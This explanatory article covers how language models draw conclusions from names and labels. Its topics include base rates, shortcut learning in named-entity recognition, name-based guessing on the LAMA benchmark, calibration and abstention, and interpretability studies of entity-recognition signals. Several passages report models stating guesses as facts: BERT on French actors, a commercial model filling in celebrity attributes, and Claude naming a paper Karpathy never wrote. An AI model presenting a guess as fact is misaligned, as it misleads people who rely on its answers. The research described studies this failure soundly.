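# How AI models judge places, organizations and people by their names and labels

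## What a name tells, and when relying on it is a shortcut

Companies, governments and researchers use language models, which are AI systems that learn patterns from large amounts of text, to decide what line of business a company is in, whether two customer files belong to one person, or where a place in a news report is. The records for these tasks nearly always include a name, and often little else. People draw conclusions from names too, and they are usually sensible. A place called St Mary's Hospital, for example, is probably a hospital. But a building can keep the name Old Fire Station for decades after a restaurant moves in. "Fire station" is a reasonable guess if a model has only the name, but it is a mistake if the model also has a photograph of the dining room.

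### Names, labels and evidence

An entity is a particular thing in the world that people can name, such as a person, a company or a building. Its name is one input a model may receive. A label is a category or short description that someone has attached to the entity, such as "retail" in a company register or "military facility" in a database. Evidence here means information about the entity beyond its name and label, such as a date of birth, a satellite image or a full document. Statisticians would rightly count a name as evidence too, but the narrower definition makes it easier to ask whether a model used more than the name.

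A label records somebody's earlier judgment, which may have been wrong or may now be out of date. *MONETA* (Yüksel, Thiem and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models sort businesses by industry, notes that misclassifications are common in business registers even though experts do much of the work. Outdated labels are an issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

A model may use these inputs to try to work out what type of thing the entity is, which particular entity it is, or what attributes it has. Names help with all three, but more with some than others.

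A model can often tell what type of business a name belongs to. Yüksel and colleagues took 1,000 European businesses, 50 from each of 20 sectors in the EU's industry classification, and asked models to pick each one's sector. Random guessing would get 5% right. GPT-5 Mini got 62.0% right from the name alone, 66.8% with a satellite image added, 71.9% with text from a website, Wikipedia or Wikidata added, and 74.1% with both. The 62% probably overstates how well names work in general, because every business in the sample had a website or an entry in Wikipedia or Wikidata. The model may have seen some of these businesses in training and recalled them, which it could not do for one that opened last month.

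It is harder to tell from a name exactly who or what it refers to. The 2000 US census counted 2,376,206 people with the surname Smith. A full name leaves fewer candidates, but namesakes (different entities with the same or nearly the same name) remain, and they are a well-known source of false alerts when banks screen customers against sanctions lists.

Some names are stronger clues to a person's attributes than others. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 91% of people with the surname Garcia identified as Hispanic in the 2020 census. Most first names belong to one sex at least 95% of the time, but a few common ones are split almost evenly.

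### How much a name is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, puts a number on this. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, meaning how common the property is in the population under consideration before anyone looks at the single case. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the name occurs among entities that have the property than among those that lack it:

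likelihood ratio = P(name | property) ÷ P(name | no property)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of freight companies have the word "Logistics" in their names and 5% of other companies do. The likelihood ratio is 45 ÷ 5 = 9. In a port town where one company in five handles freight, the prior odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 4, so a company with "Logistics" in its name has a 9/13, or 69%, chance of handling freight. In a national register where one company in a hundred handles freight, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or an 8% chance.

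Counting companies gives the same result and may be easier to believe. Among 10,000 companies in the national register, 100 handle freight, and 45 of those have "Logistics" in their names. Of the other 9,900, 5% have it too, which is 495 companies. Selecting every company with "Logistics" in its name therefore gives 540 companies, of which only 45 handle freight. Companies use the name the same way at the port and nationwide, but nationwide there are far more companies outside freight that could have it. So the same name deserves different confidence in different settings, and a model that has learned that "Logistics" means freight about 70% of the time has learned something that is true at the port but not nationwide.

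Published name statistics have the same problem, because a figure like 91% for Garcia already includes a base rate. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) faced this problem when it estimated borrowers' ethnicity to detect discrimination, since lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask about it. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) tested the method on mortgage applicants, who do report their ethnicity. In 2010, 14% of US adults were Hispanic, but only 7% of mortgage applicants were. A surname with a 91% share in a population that is 14% Hispanic has a likelihood ratio of about 62. Among mortgage applicants, the same ratio gives a probability of about 82% that someone with that surname is Hispanic. This rough calculation mixes census years and assumes that the ratio is the same in both populations.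 A lower base rate makes a surname strongly associated with a group a somewhat less reliable guide to ethnicity, and it can make a weakly associated surname almost useless.

The CFPB's method also shows how a name can be combined with a second clue, here an address. For each ethnic group, it multiplies the share of people with the surname who belong to the group by the fraction of the group that lives in the area, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Nationally, 22.22% of people with the surname Smith are Black and 1.56% are Hispanic. California is home to 6.03% of Black Americans but 27.76% of Hispanic Americans, so for a Smith in California the figures become 16.61% and 5.37%. The multiplication is valid only if surname and place of residence are independent within each group. In the CFPB's example, this assumption fails if Black people with the surname Jones prefer a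 certain neighborhood more than other Black people or other Joneses do. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites later work by Greengard and Gelman that analyzed the bias from this assumption and proposed a correction using voter files. The same problem arises whenever a model treats a name and a second clue as separate evidence when one partly repeats the other.

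### When reliance becomes a shortcut

A model normally learns whatever rule gets the training examples right rather than working through Bayes' rule, and several rules may fit those examples equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. Developers usually split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Any coincidence that runs through the dataset is present in both parts, so a rule that relies on it can score as well as the rule the developers wanted. Developers can tell the two rules apart only by testing on data where the coincidence doesn't hold.

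A medical study illustrates the mechanism. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

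Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from both. To isolate the cause, they then built artificial patient groups. When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the model performed consistently in Indiana. When they made it about ten times as common at one of them, scores rose on the training hospitals' patients, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The experiment strongly suggests that the model used the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, though the researchers could not rule out the effect of other differences between the hospitals.

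The hospital was real information in this case, a base rate that was good as long as the patients came from those two places. Names provide the same kind of information. A name shortcut is a learned rule that uses the name or label alone, even when better evidence is available, and fails where the name misleads. A model given only the word "Logistics" and the fact that the companies are port companies is not taking a shortcut when it answers "freight, 69%", because it has no better evidence. A high score from names alone doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut either. GPT-5 Mini gained 12 points when Yüksel and colleagues supplied text and images, so it was using at least some of what they gave it. But a test can't rule out a name shortcut if nearly every name in the test fits its entity.

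### Too much weight and too little

Making models disregard names leads to the opposite error. One of the businesses in the study by Yüksel and colleagues is Kieswerk Bahrdorf, a German firm whose website presents it as a producer and wholesaler of sand and gravel. That description suggests the wholesale category, but the correct one is mining. The name is a better guide than the website here, because a *Kieswerk* is a gravel pit. The satellite image, which shows excavation, also supports mining.

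Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found that a current model relies too much on names. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of 995 public figures, and asked three commercial models to record the occupation, age, country and gender that each text supported. When a text contradicted what the models knew about the celebrity, none of them ever chose the remembered attribute, which is better than older work would suggest. When the text gave no evidence for an attribute, the correct answer was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used a made-up one. The gap was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

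Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a reviewer who checked them against an encyclopedia would have passed nearly all of them. They still count as errors if a researcher wants to know what a document contains, because a famous name should add nothing to that. If the researcher wants to know who the person is, the name should get some weight, in proportion to how likely the text is to be about the celebrity.

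Replacing every name with a placeholder removed the effect entirely but made the gender labels somewhat less accurate. One would expect this, because most first names are strongly associated with one sex.

### Calibration, the Brier score and abstention

No single weight for a name is right everywhere, so we need to check whether a model's confidence fits the setting. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The CFPB's mortgage data can be used to check its surname-and-address estimates directly.

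| Estimated probability of being Hispanic | Average estimate | Share who reported being Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 50–60% | 55% | 47% |
| 80–90% | 86% | 75% |
| 90–100% | 97% | 90% |

The estimates are too high in the upper bands. The CFPB suggests this may be because the base rate describes the whole population, and mortgage applicants are less often Hispanic. That cannot be the full explanation, because the estimates are slightly too low in the lowest band.

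The Brier score, which goes back to Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, is a common way to measure the quality of probabilities with a single number. For yes-or-no questions, it is usually the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all cases, and lower is better. A model that gives a 69% probability that a company handles freight scores (0.69 − 1)² ≈ 0.10 if it does and 0.69² ≈ 0.48 if it does not. If the model is moved from the port to the national register and still answers 69% for every "Logistics" company, it will average about 0.44, whereas the correct 8% would average 0.08.

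The score measures more than calibration. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, gave an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who put the chance of rain at 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. On Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it counts rain and no rain separately, that forecaster scores 0.42. The forecasts in the example, which distinguished wetter occasions from drier ones, scored better, at 0.19. Brier also criticized forecasters who give only probabilities of 0 or 1 without the skill to justify them.

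Sometimes it is best to abstain, which means declining to classify, or asking for more evidence, when the available evidence does not settle the matter. The confidence needed to answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, answering does more good than harm on average only above 80% confidence, so the port company at 69% needs a closer look. Abstaining is different from treating every case below the cut-off as a "no". If the CFPB's method did that with an 80% cut-off, it would count 8,314 Hispanic mortgage applicants when 11,073 had reported being Hispanic, and 13% of those it counted would be wrong.

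*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) distinguishes cases where the question lacks a needed detail, cases where the supplied text lacks it, and cases where nobody could know the answer. Problems with names are mostly of the first two kinds, which more information can resolve. It is therefore more useful for a model that declines to answer to say what is missing. If two people share a name, for example, the missing detail might be a date of birth. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains and scores this skill separately from the refusal itself.

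Models have not been good at declining to answer when they lack evidence. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on unanswerable questions and found that extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Instructions can also make the problem worse. When Wang and Song promised a bonus for every specific label given instead of "cannot determine", the rate at which models substituted remembered facts for missing evidence rose by 12.4 points.

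## How training teaches models to read the name and ignore the context

Much of the early evidence on this comes from named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names in a text and marking each as a person, a place, an organization or something else. The task suits the question because a name and the words around it often both give clues to the name's type. In "The train to Madrid was late", both point to a place. In "Madrid won her first campaign in 1978", which is about the politician Patricia Madrid, the name points to a place but the rest of the sentence can only be about a person.

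### Why the name wins in training

Developers train a recognizer on sentences in which people have marked the names. The model gives each possible type a probability, and training then adjusts the model to make the right type more probable. Training usually minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right type, and this produces a push of size 1 − p on that type's score. The push is therefore 0.5 when the model gives the right type a probability of 50%, but only 0.02 when it gives 98%.

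Suppose, with invented figures, that "Madrid" occurs 1,000 times in the training sentences, 980 times as a place and 20 times as a surname. Training corrects the model after each sentence, in proportion to the probability it gave the wrong answer. An untrained model gives each answer 50%, so every correction starts at 0.5. The 980 place sentences all strengthen the link between the word "Madrid" and the answer "place". The model learns this link before it learns to use the contexts, because those vary from trains to football matches to trade summits. Once it gives "place" a probability of 98% whenever it reads "Madrid", the correction from each of those 980 sentences falls to 0.02, and the model learns almost nothing more from them about trains and summits. If the developers had hidden the name, the corrections would have stayed large until the model had learned to use the context.

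The 20 surname sentences still push with a strength of 0.98 each, for a total of 19.6. The other 980 sentences push the opposite way with a strength of 0.02 each, which also adds up to 19.6, so the association of the word "Madrid" doesn't change. The model can learn something about context from the surname sentences, but there are few of them and each is worded differently.

A test set from the same source won't reveal the problem. If 98% of its Madrids are places too, a model that always labels Madrid a place gets 98% of them right, and one that understood every context perfectly would score only two points higher. Real test sets also reuse names from the training data. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that about 65% of the words in test names had already appeared in training names in CoNLL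 2003, a Reuters news collection that is the field's standard benchmark. The figure was 64% for MUC-6, an older news collection.

### Names without contexts, and contexts without names

To test how much the word and its context each contribute, Agarwal and colleagues trained several versions of one kind of recognizer, some with only the word and others with only the rest of the sentence. They scored each version by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the true names it finds. On CoNLL, the full recognizer scored 91.0, the best version that handled each word in isolation scored 77.2, and the best context-only version scored 59.8. Even a lookup table that gave each word its most frequent type in the training data scored 67.7. On Wikipedia sentences, where fewer of the names were familiar, the full recognizer fell to 63.6 and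 the context-only version to 30.2.

The researchers ran a similar comparison on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On CoNLL, the name was again a much better clue than the context, with scores of 80.3 and 51.6. On the other two collections, the gap was only three to six points. The context-only scores may be somewhat low, because the researchers hid the words at test time but hadn't trained the model on hidden words.

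Models can also learn shortcuts from context. About a third of the organizations in CoNLL's test set appear in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", where a country's name stands for its team. A model can learn that a capitalized word followed by a number is an organization, but this rule doesn't help with the Wikipedia sentences, which contain no such results.

The models also failed to make full use of the information in their input. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the score if someone who knew the right answers could choose, for each word, between the predictions of the full recognizer and those of three versions given only part of the input. It would rise from 91.0 to 95.1 on CoNLL and from 63.6 to 76.8 on Wikipedia. These figures are upper limits, because no real system could choose that well, but they suggest that the full recognizer combined its clues badly.

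Still, people often can't tell from a sentence what type of thing a name refers to. The researchers took 200 words that the context-only recognizer had got wrong, hid each word and asked people to work out its type from the sentence. The most popular answer was right for only 47. When people saw the word without the sentence, they got 132 right. The comparison favors names because the researchers picked words that a model had already misclassified from context. But it supports the objection to this line of research that models may rely on names because names are often the best evidence.

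### A test in which the name misleads

A fair test therefore needs sentences in which the context shows what the name refers to, but the name alone suggests the wrong answer. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues built such a test from Wikipedia in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021). They started with disambiguation pages, which list things that share a name. The page for "Bromwich", for example, leads to a town, a football club and the rugby player Kenny Bromwich. The researchers assumed that "Bromwich" in the player's own article means the player, and looked up his type in a database.

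They then ran two recognizers on each sentence, a popular system from Stanford and one that used only context. To build the second, they replaced the names in Wikipedia with their types and trained a simple model on five-word sequences of the resulting text. It classified a name by putting each type in the name's place and choosing the one that made the sentence most likely. For "[blank] is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", it gave a 61% chance that the blank was a place. The missing word is "Obama", which is also the name of a Japanese city.

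Ghaddar and colleagues kept a sentence only if the Stanford system was wrong with a confidence above 0.85 and the context-only system was right by a clear margin. After a person had removed the 1.3% that were faulty or unclear, 5,275 sentences remained. They also collected 5,192 control sentences in which the same names have the meaning one would expect, such as Obama the president. All the models in this table had learned from CoNLL's training sentences:

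| Model | CoNLL test | Misleading names | Same names, expected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-base | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The five models scored within about one point of each other on CoNLL, and the one with the highest score did worst on misleading names. Anyone choosing by CoNLL score alone would have picked the model that ignored context most. The control sentences rule out difficulty with Wikipedia's style as the cause of the errors.

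A larger model made no difference, as the last two rows show, and neither did a training set four times the size. This would be expected if the problem is what the examples reward, since more sentences of the same kind reward the same thing. Adding noise to the names during training did help. The last two models seem to do better than the first three because of how BERT first learned. Google trained BERT to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the rest of the text, which is practice at using context when the name is missing. The BERT-LSTM model only took BERT's output as its input, while the last two models are BERT itself with some further training. When Ghaddar and colleagues replaced most of what BERT had learned with random values before that further training, its score on misleading names fell to the level of the first three.

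The researchers set their thresholds to pick out roughly the 5,000 hardest cases from 440,000 mentions, and an existing system got every one wrong, so these scores are not error rates for ordinary text. The problem also occurs in other languages. On machine-translated versions in seven of them, BERT models scored between 54 and 72 on misleading names.

### Guessing facts from how a name sounds

A model can also use a name to guess facts it has never read. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, a benchmark that tests language models' factual knowledge by having them fill in blanks, as in "The native language of Jean Marais is [blank]." BERT did well enough that they suggested such models might one day replace databases of facts.

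*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) questions whether BERT's correct answers about people's languages all came from knowing the facts. BERT correctly answered French for the actor Jean Marais. But for four other French-speaking actors, it answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. Most people with Italian-sounding names in the benchmark do speak Italian, so a model can score well by guessing from the sound of a name.

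The researchers measured the effect by deleting questions whose answers a name gives away. They first removed every question whose answer is part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Then, for people's names, they split each name into its words and had BERT complete the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following language: [blank]" for each word, replacing "language" with "city" or "country" where the question called for it. They deleted the question if its right answer was among BERT's top three completions for any word in the name. The scores below are the percentage of questions that the smaller BERT model answered correctly.

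| Question | Share deleted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of a product | 81% | 85.6 | 31.4 |
| What something is named after | 75% | 61.6 | 5.0 |
| Language a person used | 63% | 65.0 | 37.7 |
| Native language | 58% | 72.2 | 45.8 |
| Nationality | 56% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Place of birth | 23% | 21.1 | 9.8 |

Across all types of question, the average fell from 29.2 to 20.2. The zeros for nationality probably come from the wording, since the benchmark's expected answer for "Harumi Inoue is a [blank] citizen" was "Japan", although the natural word is "Japanese". More than half of the nationality questions failed the name filter, which shows that the model still had the associations.

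The questions that remained after the filtering were harder mainly for a model that depended on names. Poerner and colleagues had also built a version of BERT that received, in place of the name, a list of numbers summarizing the entity's links and text in Wikipedia. It scored 29.1 on the full benchmark, almost the same as ordinary BERT, but fell only to 28.2 after the filtering. If the remaining questions were harder in general, for example because they concern more obscure people, its score would probably have fallen further.

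A third version received both the name and the Wikipedia summary. It had the best average both before filtering (36.2) and after (31.1), so names were useful overall. But on the native-language questions that survived the filter, it scored 74.7, while the version without names scored 81.9. Adding an unhelpful name made the answers worse, even though the model also had better evidence in the summary.

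"Italian" is a reasonable guess if all one has is the name Daniel Ceccaldi, but not once one learns that he acted in French films. BERT's answer was a problem because nothing marked it as a guess. A database with no entry for Ceccaldi returns nothing, whereas BERT filled in the blank for him just as it did for Marais, so a reader could not tell a remembered fact from an inference about surnames. A model should either give such a guess a probability that reflects how often guesses from similar names are wrong, or abstain.

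Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, tested a multilingual version of BERT in 53 languages. For each fact it got right, they searched the Wikipedia text it was trained on for a passage containing both the subject and the answer. Some correct answers had no such passage in that language, and many of these were easy to guess, such as that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean or that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D. The search would have missed passages that used a different form of a name, so some of these facts may have been in the text.

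### Judging whether one sentence follows from another

The LAMA questions gave BERT only a name to go on. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that names affected models' answers even when the question contained all the information they needed. It tested three large models of the time, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, on judging whether one statement follows from another. For example, if India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and replacing India with Helsinki and rice with apples leaves the inference just as valid.

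The first experiment replaced the first statement in each pair with an unrelated one about the same entities. "George Bush resided in Texas", for example, doesn't establish that he is a politician from Texas. Each model was also asked separately whether the conclusion was true. When a model had judged the conclusion true, it was about twice as likely to say, wrongly, that the conclusion followed from the new statement (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). These figures are slightly imprecise because about a tenth of the new pairs were valid by accident.

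The second experiment changed only the names. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the valid inferences with their original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5% with rarely mentioned names, and 55.3% with common names. The other two models also accepted fewer with changed names. McKenna and colleagues concluded that names work as "indices" to remembered statements. With the original names, the model could recall the conclusion and accept it. With other names, it had to rely on the meaning of the verbs, and it did this worst for the entities that appeared most often in its training data.

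Remembering facts made the models look better at inference than they were. "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube" is a valid inference with a well-known conclusion. "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube" also has a well-known conclusion, but it is invalid because a company can own something it never bought. The researchers separated the cases where memory gives the right answer from those where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. The size of the gap depends on the data, however. On a second dataset, PaLM scored 87.1 and 83.4.

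Hiding the names narrowed the gap on the main dataset, though for GPT-3.5 it was still 67.1 to 18.8. It also made the models rely more on another shortcut, their tendency to accept an inference when the conclusion used a more common expression than the first statement. This shortcut is often right, because general words are more common than specific ones. When a model can't use the name, it may fall back on the next easiest rule.

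Telling the models to ignore what they had learned in training changed little. Two of the three had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so the tendency must start in that first stage of training. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a company that supplies a model with its staff rulebook to answer questions from. The model's answers may come from its training data instead.

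### Current models

By 2026 the clearest failure, answering from what a model learned in training even when the text contradicts it, seemed to have become rarer. The commercial models that Wang and Song tested with celebrity names instead made mistakes when the text left out the relevant information. Those mistakes are closer to BERT's guesses about French actors than to the errors on misleading Wikipedia sentences.

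Benchmark scores for named-entity recognition can't confirm the improvement. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) trained eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on the task. The best scored 93.9 on CoNLL, less than a point above Flair-LSTM, the much older model that scored 27.6 on misleading names.

Zhan, Wang and Huang conclude that their models do not rely on memorized pairs of names and types. Their main test replaced the type labels with arbitrary letters, such as C for "place", and the scores barely changed. But the test did not change the names. If "Madrid" is labeled C throughout the training sentences, a model can learn that Madrid is a C as easily as it can learn that Madrid is a place. They also argue that the models can't have memorized the answers beforehand, because the models did much worse with only five examples than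 after full training. This is evidence against memorization before training on the task, but the models could still have learned a name shortcut during that training.

Zhan and colleagues' analysis of errors gives some reason for doubt. Giving a name the wrong type accounted for 38.2% of all errors by one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 29.0% for an older BERT-based system. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", Llama marked "Permian" as a place, while the benchmark's rules put names used as adjectives under "miscellaneous". Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model's existing associations with the word overrode the rules. The example is weak, though, because the Permian is a region and the rule is a convention.

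The strongest recent evidence concerns shortcuts in general rather than names. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave eight language models the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but first deleted all the nouns, names included. In earlier studies, people had found many such sentences difficult or impossible to judge. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept:

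share kept = (score without nouns − chance) ÷ (normal score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%, so a model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps 47% of its above-chance accuracy. On MNLI, a widely used benchmark in which words like "not" often signal a contradiction, the seven models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70%. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same seven kept between 14% and 29%.

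Because the models might have seen MNLI before, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new test items, most of them from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues to the right answer. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the imitations, although none could have seen them. When the researchers deleted the small grammatical words instead, the advantage reversed. So current models still use easy cues when the data contains them, and a benchmark full of such cues will overstate what they understand.

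This is compatible with the finding that models use remembered statements. McKenna and colleagues tested whether a model treated the conclusion as true, whereas Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether the wording of the test had appeared in training data. Deleting the nouns also removes the names that would trigger a model's recall.

The eighth model, Grok 4.7, was the exception, and it reasons before it answers. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, and its normal score was higher on ANLI, the benchmark with fewer giveaways. Reasoning may help a model use the whole sentence, but this evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task. Reasoning may also help only when the sentence contains the answer, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions.

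## What a language model does when it reads a name

Hiding or swapping a name shows whether the name affects a model's answer, but not how. To learn how, researchers read and alter the numbers inside a model while it processes text. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Jordan" can include information from the "Michael" before it. Thousands of small units called neurons then change each token's list separately. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored in these neurons.

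### From the name to the facts

It is often hard to infer much about a person from one part of their name. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith share a first name, but that doesn't make them more likely to play the same sport. In a 2023 series of posts, researchers at Google DeepMind studied how a model gets from an athlete's full name to the sport, using two-token names of athletes in American football, baseball and basketball. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the surname's position, and neurons in the next five layers map the pair to a sport. In isolation, those five layers gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

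The five layers start from the sum of one list for the first name and one for the surname, and a sum can mislead. Suppose a neuron gives each first name and each surname a score, adds the two, and signals "basketball" when the total is above 1. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both totals must be above 1, and the four scores must add up to more than 2. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan use the same four scores, so at least one of their totals must also be above 1, and the neuron would wrongly signal "basketball" for someone who only shares parts of two famous names.

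A neuron can avoid this by responding only to the combination:

output = max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1)

Here "Michael" and "Jordan" are each 1 if that part of the name is present and 0 if not. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan.

The DeepMind team's experiments ruled out the simplest theory, that many neurons of this sort each respond to certain full names and retrieve everything the model has learned about the person at once. When the team disabled neurons one at a time and checked nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact mostly didn't matter for the others. The layers also depended on each other's results, so the model does not recognize the name in a single step.

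The team next theorized that the earlier layers turn each full name into a code that has little in common with the codes for similar names, and that later layers look up the code. The evidence was mixed. The neurons' output was typically 60% to 70% of the way from a plain sum to a full combination. However, a simple classifier could read some information about the sport from the early layers, and known names produced stronger output there than unknown ones. Neither would happen if those layers only produced arbitrary codes. The team wrote that it had "mostly failed" to explain the whole computation. Still, the results suggest that the model mainly looks up the full name, with some influence left over from its parts. That influence might contribute to guesses from how a name sounds, although the team didn't test this.

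Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that give access to a single entity. They gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" for 200 well-known entities, and recorded every neuron's response at the last token of the name. After adjusting for each neuron's usual activity, they ranked the neurons by

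stability = (average response)² ÷ spread of the responses

A neuron therefore ranks high if it responds strongly to the entity whatever the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of the 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses these neurons to recall facts. When they reversed the response of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The researchers also replaced the name in questions with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activated the missing entity's neuron at that position. On questions the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among the model's five most likely next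 tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron.

The 63.3% is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in other model families. And it isn't clear that every one of these neurons stands for an entity rather than a word. In the list Yona and colleagues published, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the response at the end of the name.

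### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model also needs some way to tell whether it knows anything about the name it is reading. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that track this. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the cases in between.

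They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's list of numbers into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns directions. For each direction, Ferrando and colleagues calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A direction that responds to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones, for example, scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. To find directions that work for any type of entity, each one was judged by its score on the type where it did worst. The best were in the middle layers. One responded to familiar names such as LeBron James, and another responded to unfamiliar ones, including altered versions of real names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men".

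Altering these signals changed the model's answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, it declined nearly all of them and also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The results for the larger Gemma and for Llama 3.1 were similar but less pronounced.

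The signals also affect how the model retrieves facts about a name. Attention heads in later layers carry attributes from the last token of the name to the position where the model produces its answer, and they attend more to the name when it is familiar. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced this flow even for names the model knew. So a model that treats a name as unfamiliar may decline to answer more often and also retrieve less about the name.

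Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default makes Claude say it has too little information to answer, and a signal for known entities switches that circuit off. The name Michael Jordan activates this signal, so Claude answers "basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't, but when Anthropic's researchers activated the signal artificially, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so other mechanisms probably contribute.

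### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

The recognition signal depends mainly on the name, but whether the model can answer depends on the question. A model might have read a footballer's name in hundreds of match reports without reading where he was born. If someone asks for his birthplace, the familiar name can switch off the tendency to decline, even though the lookup finds no birthplace. The model then gives whatever answer seems most plausible.

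When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. This was a sensible guess, since Karpathy is known for work in that field, but Claude presented it as a fact. When the researchers strongly suppressed the familiarity signals, Claude eventually declined to answer.

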